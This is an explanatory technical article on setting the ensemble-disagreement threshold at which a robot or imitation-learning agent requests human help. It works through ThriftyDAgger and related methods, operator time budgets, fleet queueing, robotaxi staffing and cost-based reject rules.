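# Setting the disagreement threshold at which a robot or learning agent asks a human for help

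## What a disagreement threshold decides

A disagreement threshold is a number that determines when a robot, or any other agent with a learned controller, asks a person for help. The agent runs several separately trained copies of its controller, and at every step each copy proposes an action. The agent then computes a single score for how much the proposals differ and asks for help if the score is above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of calls to the person but makes the agent more likely to keep acting alone in situations it cannot handle.

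The method grew out of imitation learning, where an agent learns a policy (a rule that turns sensor readings into actions) from recorded demonstrations. When an agent simply copies demonstrations, small errors lead it into states that no demonstrator visited, where it makes larger ones. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, corrects this by having an expert supply the right action in the states the learner reaches, but labelling every state takes a lot of expert time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes two arrangements that need less expert time. Under human-gated takeover, a person watches the robot and takes control when something looks wrong. Under robot-gated requests, the robot asks for help. One person can't constantly watch several robots, so each robot has to use the threshold to determine when to ask.

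### The ensemble and its score

A policy ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately to do the same task. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) used five networks for a simulated task in which a robot arm threads a ring over a peg. They trained each network on its own bootstrapped sample of the 2,687 state-action pairs from 30 human demonstrations. A bootstrapped sample is drawn at random with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. The networks propose nearly the same action in states that the demonstrations cover densely, because they have all fitted much the same examples there. Their proposals diverge in states with no demonstrations, where no data constrains them to agree.

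In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) could check the link between agreement and familiarity directly on a pendulum, because its state consists of two numbers and can be plotted. The states in which their ten networks agreed lay close around those in the training data. A rival rule let the learner act wherever its action matched the expert's. Those states lay in patches all over the plot, wherever the two control laws happened to coincide, and were often dangerous. Nobody can draw such a plot for a robot that uses cameras, so the evidence for the link there is indirect.

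The disagreement score used here follows ThriftyDAgger: take the variance of each component of the action across the members, then average over the components. With $K$ members and $D$ action components,

$$u(s)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(a_{kj}(s)-\bar a_j(s)\bigr)^2$$

where $a_{kj}(s)$ is component $j$ of the action that member $k$ proposes in state $s$, and $\bar a_j(s)$ is the members' mean for that component. Suppose a gripper slides over a table and an action is a displacement in centimetres, to the right and forward. Five members might propose the following.

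| Member | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.0, 0.0) |
| 2 | (1.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.2) | (1.2, −0.4) |
| 4 | (1.0, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| 5 | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.0) |
| Mean | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.2) |
| Variance of each component | 0.004 and 0.004 | 0.136 and 0.192 |
| Score | 0.004 | 0.164 |

With the threshold at 0.05, the gripper acts alone in the familiar state and asks for help in the unfamiliar one. The mean actions don't show which state is unfamiliar, because (0.7, 0.2) looks as reasonable as (1.0, 0.2).

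Users want the score to track epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. More demonstrations around the unfamiliar state would make the five proposals more similar. Aleatoric noise is randomness that more data would not remove, such as a flickering sensor or a demonstrator who passes an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next. The score does not separate the two perfectly, so noise can also raise it.

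### Asking, taking over and handing back

The robot asks for help when $u(s)$ exceeds the threshold and otherwise carries out the mean of the members' proposals. A request is followed by a takeover, the period in which the person controls the robot with a joystick, a keyboard or clicks on a camera image. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, assume that the robot can pause until the person reaches the controls. This assumption is reasonable for a gripper above a piece of cloth but not for a car at speed.

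Returning control to the robot needs a separate rule. If control returns as soon as the warning signal drops below the level that raised it, a signal that hovers around that level makes control switch back and forth. Each switch takes up the person's time, because she has to stop other work and find out what the robot is doing. In the worked example from LazyDAgger, one switch takes $L$ time units and one action takes one unit. Each takeover involves two switches, so ten takeovers of two actions each take $20L + 20$ units, while two takeovers of ten actions each take $4L + 20$.

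LazyDAgger therefore uses a stricter threshold for handing back control than for asking for help, much as a thermostat switches the heating on at one temperature and off at another. Engineers call this gap a hysteresis band. A takeover also provides a better signal, because the person is now supplying actions that the system can compare, step by step, with what the policy would have done. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot regains control when the squared distance between the human's action and its own is small and a separate estimate of the risk of failing the task is low. ThriftyDAgger uses the ensemble score to start a takeover but not to end it.

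Hoque and colleagues compared LazyDAgger's hand-back with that of SafeDAgger, an earlier algorithm, on a robot that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth, with ten trials per method. Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced SafeDAgger in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. It uses a classifier to predict when the learner's action would stray too far from the expert's. Both methods used such a classifier to decide when to ask for help, but only SafeDAgger also used it to decide when to hand control back. LazyDAgger finished the task in eight trials and changed control 21 times, compared with two trials and 53 changes for SafeDAgger, but it needed more human actions (43 against 34). Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures reached the limit on the number of actions, which Hoque and colleagues attributed to takeovers that ended too early. Ten trials is a small sample, and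 the methods differed in both hand-back threshold and hand-back signal, so the experiment does not show how much LazyDAgger's stricter threshold contributed by itself.

Another remedy is to switch control only after several consecutive evaluations agree, so that a brief fluctuation in a score does not trigger a switch. *AutoIntervene* (2026) does this and also sets separate thresholds for periods of robot control and human control.

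### Four possible outcomes

Any case, whether a single step or a whole episode, ends in one of four ways.

| | Would fail without help | Would succeed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | caught failure | wasted request |
| Agent does not ask | missed failure | correct silence |

Calling a failure "caught" assumes that the person then corrects it. Suppose 20 of 100 episodes would fail without help, and the agent asks for help in 16 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80. The miss rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The false alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The request rate, counted here per episode, is 24 out of 100, or 24%. Raising the threshold turns some wasted requests into correct silences. It also turns some caught failures into missed ones if any failures have scores in the same range.

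The table's columns are harder to fill in than its rows because, once a person has taken over, nobody sees what the robot would have done alone. One therefore cannot tell caught failures from wasted requests using an ordinary log of requests. Counting them requires runs without help, or someone to judge afterward whether the robot would have failed.

Missed failures occurred in the cloth experiment. In both of LazyDAgger's failed trials, the robot's action was far from what the person would have done, but the robot did not ask for help. SafeDAgger, which uses the same asking rule, had three such failures. A lower threshold might have caught them, but no sensible threshold can catch every failure, because all the members of an ensemble can agree on an action that does not work. In ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues make this point about "bottlenecks", states that are familiar from the demonstrations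 but still demand precision, such as the moment of grasping the ring. When they removed the risk estimate and let the robot ask based on disagreement alone, the trained policy completed 49 of 100 unaided trials instead of 73. With a person on call, it completed 18 of 20 instead of 20 of 20. The two-trial difference is too small to be reliable. The difference in unaided success is more convincing, but it reflects both the failures that the requests caught and the demonstrations they brought in during training.

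People use requests for help both to collect training data and to prevent failures, so a threshold that works well in training may not suit operation. During training, Zhang and Cho had the agent hand over to a reference driver when it was not safe to continue. This prevented crashes and also produced examples from further along the road than a crashed car would have reached. Even a request the agent did not need may teach it something at this stage. In operation the policy no longer changes, so a request is useful only if it prevents a failure. Hoque and colleagues accordingly suggest allowing more requests during training than after deployment.

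### From hand-set numbers to computed ones

EnsembleDAgger, a 2018 preprint that appeared at a robotics conference in 2019, let the learner act only if the ensemble's variance was below one fixed threshold and the distance between the ensemble's mean action and the expert's action was below another. The second test requires the expert's action, so the full rule does more to keep training safe than to reduce the expert's work. Menda and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they tried variance thresholds of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. On the pendulum they used 0.001, and no run failed in 30 repetitions of the experiment.

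In a different pendulum test, they did compute the thresholds. They set the share of all states in which the learner might act, increased it with each round of training, and searched before each round for the threshold that produced exactly that share. This resembles a budget, but the search requires a grid over every possible state, and they called the approach intractable for more complex problems. They concede in their conclusion that they had no method for choosing the two values.

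In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues let a human driver decide when to take the wheel and logged the ensemble's disagreement each time. They set the threshold to the mean of the last quarter of the entries, reasoning that the later policies most resemble the final one. In simulation, this threshold separated safer states from riskier ones, with about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when the car started from states below it and about 7.5 when it started from states above it. Tripling the threshold made dangerous stretches of road count as safe, and cutting it to a third had the opposite effect. Because the threshold is an average, disagreement was below it at some of the moments when the driver stepped in. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to judge the finished policy and left its use as a trigger for requesting help to future work.

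Later methods mostly rely on quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the recorded scores lies. If 990 of 1,000 scores are below 0.05, for example, then 0.05 is the 0.99 quantile. ThriftyDAgger sets its asking threshold at the quantile that matches the user's chosen request rate. The recorded scores should come from a calibration set, which contains cases the networks did not train on. Networks agree unusually well on their training examples, so a threshold computed from those examples would be too low for new ones. *AutoIntervene*, for instance, sets aside successful expert runs solely for calibration.

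Fixed thresholds are still in use. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) adopts EnsembleDAgger's pair of tests, and Khanal, Kumar A V and Rana (2026), in *DISEIL*, include EnsembleDAgger among their baselines. EnsembleDAgger beat ThriftyDAgger in five of their ten simulated settings and lost in the other five. Every method collected its own demonstrations under the same budget of 20 new ones, so the comparison tests how useful the requests were but not how well either threshold controls the number of requests.

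### Why the raw number does not travel

The hand-set thresholds in EnsembleDAgger differ by a factor of 500 between two simulated tasks, but the larger ones are not necessarily more permissive, because variance depends on the units and range of the actions. If the gripper's displacements were in millimetres instead of centimetres, the score of 0.164 would become 16.4 without any change in the robot. The score also depends on the formula. ThriftyDAgger averages the component variances, which gives 0.164 for the five proposals, while HG-DAgger takes the square root of their summed squares, which gives 0.235. With ThriftyDAgger's average, software that divides by four instead of five when it computes each variance gives 0.205.

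The same ensemble with the same threshold can give different results for different learners, because the scores depend on the states a policy visits as much as on the ensemble. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) uses the ensemble's variance to penalise a learner for straying from the demonstrations, rather than to call a person. The threshold was a high quantile of the variance on expert data. When learners drew their actions from a Beta distribution, the score often stayed below the threshold, and the learners received almost uniform approval.

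A disagreement threshold is meaningful only relative to scores recorded from the same system, and there are three ways to set it from those scores. The first is to choose a target request rate and take the matching quantile. This requires no examples of failure, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the requests will catch. The second is to collect held-out runs, note which ones failed, and pick the threshold that gives a tolerable mix of misses and false alarms. Collecting enough failures takes a long time if the robot rarely fails. The third is to set a maximum error rate and use a statistical procedure that computes a threshold with a guarantee from the calibration set. The standard guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the calibration cases and the new case doesn't depend on their order. This assumption may no longer hold if the robot has since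 been retrained or moved to another building.

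## Turning a limit on human time into a request rate

People who run robots rarely know how many requests per step their operators can handle. They are more likely to know that an operator can spare twelve minutes an hour, or that one person has to look after five machines. A threshold only determines how often the disagreement score exceeds it, so they have to convert the available time into a request rate before setting the threshold.

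### Four units for a budget

| Unit | Example | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per step | 1 in 100 steps | How long each takeover lasts |
| Requests per episode | 1 in 5 episodes | How long takeovers and episodes last |
| Human-controlled steps | 10% of steps | The time lost in switching |
| Operator minutes | 12 minutes per hour | When in the hour the robot may ask |

ThriftyDAgger's target request rate is the share of steps at which the robot should ask for help. Hoque and colleagues suggest that this target could vary over the day, being lower at night when fewer operators are available.

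A request rate per step should also count only the steps the robot controls, because it can't ask for help while a person is controlling it. In the ring-and-peg training run, ThriftyDAgger made 84 requests in 10,000 steps, or 0.84%. But the robot controlled only 5,847 of those steps, so its request rate while in control was 1.4%.

### The burden formula

In ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person during one episode as

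$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the expected number of switches from robot to human control, $L$ is the delay of a switch (adding both directions together), and $I$ is the average number of actions the person performs per takeover. The unit of time is one step, in which the person performs one action.

LazyDAgger, an earlier paper by Hoque and colleagues, used the formula $B = LC + D$, where $C$ is the number of switches in both directions, $L$ is the delay of a single switch, and $D$ is the total number of human actions in the episode. The two formulas give the same burden when each uses its own inputs, but putting LazyDAgger's switch count into the later formula would count every takeover twice.

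Limiting $C$ is enough when $L$ is much larger than $I$. For example, takeovers might last 5 to 25 actions. If the operator has to walk over from another job and $L$ is 100 steps, each takeover takes 105 to 125 steps, so a cap on their number fixes the burden to within about 20%. If the operator is already at the controls and $L$ is only 2, each takeover takes 7 to 27 steps, and the same cap allows burdens that differ almost fourfold.

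Long takeovers can exceed a time budget even when requests are rare. In ThriftyDAgger's training run with 84 requests, the person performed 4,153 of the 10,000 actions, an average of 49 per takeover. SafeDAgger made 334 requests in a run of the same length, but the person performed only 1,540 actions. The total burdens are $84L + 4{,}153$ and $334L + 1{,}540$, which are equal when the delay $L$ is about 10.5 steps. With a shorter delay, ThriftyDAgger took up more of the person's time despite making a quarter as many requests, but its long takeovers also supplied more training examples.

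For a total allowance of $\Gamma$ steps per episode, the formula gives a limit of $C \le \Gamma/(L+I)$. Both $L$ and $I$ should come from measured takeovers. They may need to be measured again if the threshold changes, because with a higher threshold the robot asks for help only in the states with the most disagreement, which people may take longer to resolve.

### From steps to episodes and minutes

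If the robot asks at a share $p$ of steps and an episode has $T$ steps, the expected number of requests is $pT$. ThriftyDAgger's ring-and-peg task had a target of 1% and a limit of 175 steps, which gives $0.01 \times 175 = 1.75$ requests in a full-length episode. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one request would be

$$1-(1-p)^T = 1-0.99^{175} \approx 0.83$$

Even if the robot asks for help on only 1% of steps, 83% of 175-step episodes will need a person. For only one episode in five to include a request, the rate would have to be $1-0.8^{1/175}$, or about 0.13% of steps.

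Using the maximum episode length overstates both the expected number of requests and the chance of at least one if most episodes end early. ThriftyDAgger completed 86 training episodes in 10,000 steps, an average of 116 steps each. At that length, the expected number of requests is 1.16 and the chance of at least one is about 69%. Neither calculation accounts for the steps that the person controls, when no new request can occur.

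Converting an operator's minutes into a request rate requires knowing how long a switch of control, a human action and a robot step each take. Suppose an operator has 12 minutes an hour for one robot, the two switches take 30 seconds together, and a takeover consists of 15 actions at two seconds each. Each request then takes one minute, so the operator can answer 12 an hour. If the robot waits during the switches, it controls itself for the other 48 minutes. At one step per second that is 2,880 steps, so the maximum request rate is 12 in 2,880, or 0.42% of robot-controlled steps. If takeovers last 45 actions, each request takes two minutes and the maximum rate falls to 0.21%.

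### Why requests come in bursts

Steps are not independent in practice. A gripper that has slipped into an unfamiliar state at step 60 is usually still there at step 61, and the score is still high. Suppose the score is above the threshold at 1% of steps in 100 episodes of 175 steps each, or 175 steps in all. If those steps were scattered at random, they would fall in about 83 episodes. If they came in runs of 25, there would be seven runs, in seven episodes at most. Both cases average 1.75 steps above the threshold per episode, but the operator would be needed in far more episodes in the first.

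The number of requests in those seven runs depends on the handing-back threshold. If the person keeps control until the trouble is over, there are seven requests. If control returns after every five steps while the score is still high, there can be 35. Participants in a ThriftyDAgger user study similarly complained that SafeDAgger repeatedly asked for help in very similar states. A stricter handing-back threshold reduces $C$ but increases $I$, so it saves time only if the avoided switches would have taken longer than the extra human actions.

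A designer can also merge nearby alarms. With a window of ten steps, alarms at steps 40, 41, 44 and 120 become two requests. Merging saves the operator time only if the live robot sends one call per group of alarms and the operator stays for the whole disturbance. A designer who estimates the request rate from unaided runs will count far too many requests unless she merges the logged alarms the same way the live system will. The estimate is still approximate, because a takeover leads the robot into states that an unaided run would not have reached.

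### One operator for several robots

When several robots share an operator, the important quantity is occupancy, the share of the operator's time that requests take up. Suppose each robot averages one request per ten minutes of working alone, and each request takes a minute on average. At one step per second, each robot then asks for help on 0.17% of the steps it controls. A standard queueing model for one server and a fixed group of machines gives the following results, assuming independent requests and exponentially distributed times.

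| Robots | Operator's occupancy | Average wait per request | Robots waiting, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 28 seconds | 0.2 |
| 10 | 79% | 1 min 44 s | 1.4 |
| 15 | 96% | 4 min 34 s | 4.4 |

Every row meets the same target rate. The waits grow with occupancy because a robot is more likely to ask for help while the operator is helping another. Bursts that affect several robots at once would make the waits even longer.

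A robot needs something safe to do while it waits for help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told a US senator that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A robot that cannot pause or retreat safely needs a limit on waiting time as well as a target request rate.

The budget can also be a cap on how many people are needed at once. *Vehicle Routing Problems in the Age of Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts the remote controllers a fleet occupies in each time interval and requires that number to stay within the budget. A route planner can meet this limit by rescheduling trips, but nobody knows in advance when a disagreement score will rise, so a threshold can only keep demand under the cap with some probability. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw and Hampshire, 2019)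 calculates such a probability for a support centre whose requests arrive in large batches, and uses it to choose the number of staff.

Some waiting may be worth accepting. In a simulation of remotely driven lorries, *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), losses rose steeply with fewer than 0.6 operators per vehicle. Yet the net gain was higher at 0.5 operators per vehicle, because the saving in wages outweighed the cost of delays. Those operators drive the lorries, so the ratio doesn't apply to robots that need only occasional help.

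The order in which operators answer requests also matters. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of assigning a small group of people to 100 simulated robots. Its new algorithm achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the other methods. A fleet may therefore perform poorly because of how requests are prioritized rather than because of the threshold.

### Ten people and three simulated robots

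ThriftyDAgger's user study measured requests, waiting and the operator's other work. Hoque and colleagues had ten participants look after three simulated robots doing the ring-and-peg task while playing a card-matching memory game. A chime signalled when to leave the game and help. Robots that needed help joined a queue, and the participant served them in order of arrival until the queue was empty. Participants did not see the disagreement scores, according to the project's website. Each participant tried every method, in random order, for 350 time steps.

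| Average per session | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 234.1 | 219.5 | 179.4 |
| Seconds spent controlling robots | 448.0 | 415.3 | 365.4 |
| Pairs found in the memory game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Tasks completed by the robots | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Idle steps per robot | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |

ThriftyDAgger made 64% fewer requests than SafeDAgger but reduced the time spent controlling robots by only 18%, because its takeovers lasted about 23 actions, compared with 11 for SafeDAgger. Counting only requests would have greatly overstated the time saved. The interruptions themselves also seem to have lowered game scores, since participants found almost twice as many pairs with ThriftyDAgger. They also reported more frustration with SafeDAgger, but the burden formula does not include frustration.

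With ThriftyDAgger, the robots waited even though the person had time to spare. Participants acted in 51% of the time steps, and the robots asked for help in about 1% of the steps they controlled, but each robot was still idle for 7% of the session.

The study does not isolate the effect of the threshold. SafeDAgger used a fixed threshold that its inventors recommended, Hoque and colleagues tuned LazyDAgger's threshold by hand, and ThriftyDAgger computed its threshold from a target rate. The methods also differ in the signal that triggers a request and the rule for handing back control. Idle times varied widely among the ten participants, with standard deviations of 19.3 steps for ThriftyDAgger and 14.1 for SafeDAgger, so the difference in waiting is less certain than the difference in game scores.

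### Staffing figures from robotaxi fleets

Robotaxi companies provide the largest current examples of remote help, though their vehicles mostly ask for advice and do not hand over the controls. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. According to the Swedish trade article *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (Elektroniktidningen, 2026), the Chinese company WeRide reported 40 vehicles per operator for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier. The article also gives 20 for WeRide's competitor Pony AI and 3 for WeRide's service in Saudi Arabia, so the ratio can vary more than tenfold within one company.

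The request rate can't be calculated from these ratios. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo's figures do give a rough upper limit on human time per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet gives over 400,000 rides a week, which leaves at most about 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride. The actual time is lower, since agents are not always busy.

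In its letter to the senator, Waymo wrote that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. A fleet can therefore send many more requests than its staff handle, so anyone converting a limit on human time into a request rate has to decide whether to count all requests sent or only those that staff handle.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo vehicles asked for help at about the same time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog and delayed responses. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted over 1,500 stalled vehicles. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least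 63 cases. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some stuck robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first.

Nobody could have predicted that queue from a monthly average. If 1,500 vehicles requested help at once and 70 agents needed 30 seconds for each, the last vehicle would wait almost eleven minutes. Waymo responded by giving its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, brings in more staff or reduces the number of vehicles available. Raising the threshold during a surge would also shorten the queue, at the risk of more missed failures.

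## Weighing missed failures against wasted requests

A designer who has turned her operators' time into a number of requests still doesn't know how many failures those requests will catch. That depends on how far apart the disagreement score places the cases that would fail and the cases that would succeed. An invented example makes this easy to calculate. A robot runs 1,000 episodes, 50 of which would fail without help. Each episode has one score, such as the logarithm of the highest ensemble variance before the point at which help would come too late. After rescaling, the successes' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the failures' scores follow one with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. (With a real robot, someone has to estimate both distributions from recorded runs.)

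If $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$, the expected number of requests at threshold $t$ is

$$R(t)=950\,[1-\Phi(t)]+50\,[1-\Phi(t-1.5)]$$

To limit the robot to 100 requests, the threshold has to be about 1.42. The robot then asks for help in 27 of the 50 episodes that would fail without it and in 73 that would succeed. Choosing 100 episodes at random would catch only five failures, so the disagreement score is useful, but the robot still fails in 23 episodes without asking for help.

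### Moving the threshold

| Threshold | Requests | Failures caught | Failures missed | Wasted requests | Share of requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 37 | 15 | 35 | 22 | 42% |
| 1.42 | 100 | 27 | 23 | 73 | 27% |
| 1.00 | 185 | 35 | 15 | 151 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 254 | 39 | 11 | 215 | 15% |
| 0.22 | 438 | 45 | 5 | 393 | 10% |
| −0.50 | 706 | 49 | 1 | 657 | 7% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of failures caught against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It rises steeply and then flattens. Lowering the threshold from 2.00 to 1.42 leads to about six extra requests for each additional failure caught, compared with about 29 when lowering it from 0.75 to 0.22.

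The threshold only selects a point on this curve, and no point on it has both at most 100 requests and at most five missed failures. A better score would change the curve. If the failures had a mean score of 2.5 instead of 1.5, catching 45 of them would take about 151 requests instead of 438, and 100 requests would catch about 42 instead of 27.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, make the same point about warning systems in general: overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe cases limits the achievable tradeoff, even with unlimited data. They tested this on simulated grasps, using a neural network's estimate of each grasp's chance of success. When the system missed 5% of failures, it raised false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. When it missed 10%, the false alarm rate was 4%. With random numbers in place of the estimate,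 the system had to raise false alarms on 90 to 95% of successful grasps to keep misses within the same limits. With a score as good as the original estimate, catching 45 failures in the 1,000 episodes would take only about 83 requests.

Ensemble disagreement can be a much weaker predictor of failure than that. In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) trained policies until they succeeded about half the time, then recorded 100 unaided episodes per task. In a simulated cube-stacking task, the variance among five policies triggered a request in 81% of failing episodes but also in 69% of successful ones. Under the normal model, these rates imply that the mean scores for failing and successful episodes were only about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The paper's own score, which measures how well a policy can reconstruct its chosen action from a noisy version, triggered requests in 88% of failing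 episodes and 23% of successful ones, which implies a gap of about 1.9 standard deviations. At the same rates, if a robot failed in 50 of 1,000 episodes, the ensemble would make 696 requests to catch about 40 failures, while the paper's score would make about 262 to catch 44.

In a charger-plugging task, the ensemble seemed to do worse than chance, requesting help in 22% of failing episodes and 73% of successful ones. This result calls for some caution, because the reported accuracy of 37% is impossible with those two rates. In any case, a designer whose score separates failures from successes poorly will gain more from repairing or replacing the score than from adjusting the threshold.

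### Why rare failures produce wasted requests

The miss rate and the false alarm rate do not show how many requests an operator will find unnecessary. That also depends on the base rate, the share of episodes that would fail without help. If $h$ is the share of failures caught, $f$ the false alarm rate and $\pi$ the base rate, the share of requests that are needed is

$$\frac{h\pi}{h\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

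Researchers who study alarms call this the positive predictive value. With the threshold at 1.42, $h$ is 53% and $f$ is 7.7%. The following results are for 1,000 episodes at different base rates, with $h$ and $f$ held fixed.

| Episodes that would fail | Failures caught | Wasted requests | Share of requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 106 | 62 | 63% |
| 50 | 27 | 73 | 27% |
| 10 | 5 | 77 | 6% |

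As the robot improves, it has fewer failures to catch, so a larger share of its requests are wasted. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that warnings are often mostly false even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. Tests on a policy that fails half the time, like those of Lee and colleagues, will therefore make requests look far more useful than they will be once the robot rarely fails.

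### What a request has to save

Neither rate determines the best point on the curve. For that, the designer needs to know what a request and a missed failure cost, in the same unit. Suppose every request takes up two minutes of an operator's time, whether or not the robot needed help, and a missed failure costs 40 minutes of cleaning up and starting again. If help always works, asking costs two minutes. Not asking costs 40 minutes multiplied by the probability $p$ that the episode will fail. The robot should therefore ask when

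$$p>\frac{\text{cost of a request}}{\text{cost of a missed failure}}=\frac{2}{40}=0.05$$

This rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) studied a machine that could reject a character instead of classifying it, and looked for the policy with the lowest expected cost. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then derived a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. A robot's request for help corresponds to a rejection, and a missed failure to a misread character.

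To turn the rule into a threshold on the score, the designer needs the probability of failure at each score $u$. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of failure as

$$\frac{p(u)}{1-p(u)}=\frac{50}{950}\,e^{1.5u-1.125}$$

The exponential is the ratio of the two normal densities at $u$. At the cut-off the odds must equal $0.05/0.95$, which happens to be the same as $50/950$, so the exponent must be zero and the threshold is 0.75. It lies exactly halfway between the two means only because the cost ratio equals the base rate. For a failure mean $\mu$, a base rate $\pi$ and a cost ratio $c$, the threshold is

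$$u^*=\frac{\mu}{2}+\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)$$

With the weights on missed failures and wasted requests unchanged, the threshold would be −0.29 for a robot that failed in 200 of 1,000 episodes and 1.85 for one that failed in 10. A robot that improves should therefore ask for help less readily, even if the score distributions stay the same.

At a threshold of 0.75, the robot makes about 254 requests and misses 11 failures, which together take up 961 minutes. A budget of 100 requests brings the total to 1,139 minutes, and never asking or always asking brings it to 2,000. The total changes slowly near its minimum, and thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0 both give about 988 minutes. Rough estimates of how long requests and failures take are therefore good enough. If the designer believed that a request took three minutes when it really took two, she would choose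 a threshold of about 1.04 and lose only about 35 minutes over the 1,000 episodes.

The designer doesn't need an accurate probability for every episode either, because Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the cut-off the probability is on (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). The robot should ask whether an episode has a 12% or a 60% chance of failing. But errors near the cut-off do change decisions, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. It describes an alternative that chooses the thresholds from the ROC curve to minimize total cost. This method is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and has performed better on real data.

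A single threshold also assumes that a higher score always means a higher chance of failure. Bottleneck states, where the ensemble agrees on an action that fails, violate this assumption. If ten of the 50 failures were of this kind and had scores distributed like those of the successes, catching 45 failures would take about 646 requests instead of 438.

### The price implied by a budget

Chow's 1957 paper also considered how to minimize errors for a given rejection rate. A designer faces the same problem when the number of requests is fixed. The robot should ask in the episodes most likely to fail until it has used all its requests. If it asked in an episode with a 5% chance of failing and stayed silent in one with a 20% chance, moving the request to the second would catch more failures on average. The designer can set this threshold without deciding how much worse a missed failure is than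 a wasted request, as long as all missed failures are equally bad.

An episode at the threshold of 1.42 has a 12.6% chance of failing, so one more request would save an average of 0.126 × 40, or about 5 minutes. The 100-request limit therefore leads to the same decisions as having no limit but counting each request as about 5 minutes of lost time. Since a request takes only two minutes, extending the operator's shift would be worthwhile if the overhead came to less than three minutes per additional request. A budget can also be too large. If the operator could answer 438 requests, the last of them would save less than a minute each but take two, so the robot should leave part of that budget unused.

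Missed failures often differ in severity, so the decision to ask for help should depend on expected loss rather than on the probability of failure alone. A 4% chance of breaking something that takes an hour to replace is an expected loss of 2.4 minutes, which justifies a two-minute request. A 20% chance of dropping a block that takes five minutes to retrieve is an expected loss of only one minute, so the same request would waste time. Disagreement among the policies doesn't measure severity, but a designer can set a lower threshold for the parts of a task where failures are more severe. Separate thresholds can also help when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's single cut-off no longer gives the best tradeoff in that case, and proposed a different threshold for each class. The evidence comes from satellite-style image classification,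 so it only suggests that separate thresholds for different tasks might help a robot.

### Help that doesn't always work

An operator may arrive too late or be unable to rescue the episode. If help prevents a would-be failure with probability $q$, a request saves $pq \times 40$ minutes on average, and the rule becomes

$$p>\frac{\text{cost of a request}}{q\times\text{cost of a missed failure}}$$

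With $q=0.8$, the cut-off probability rises from 5% to 6.25% and the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.91, so the robot makes 209 requests instead of 254. With $q=0.5$, it makes 131. Less effective help justifies fewer requests, although a designer who sees rescues fail may want the robot to ask more often. If $q$ is below 0.05, no request is worth two minutes, even when failure is certain.

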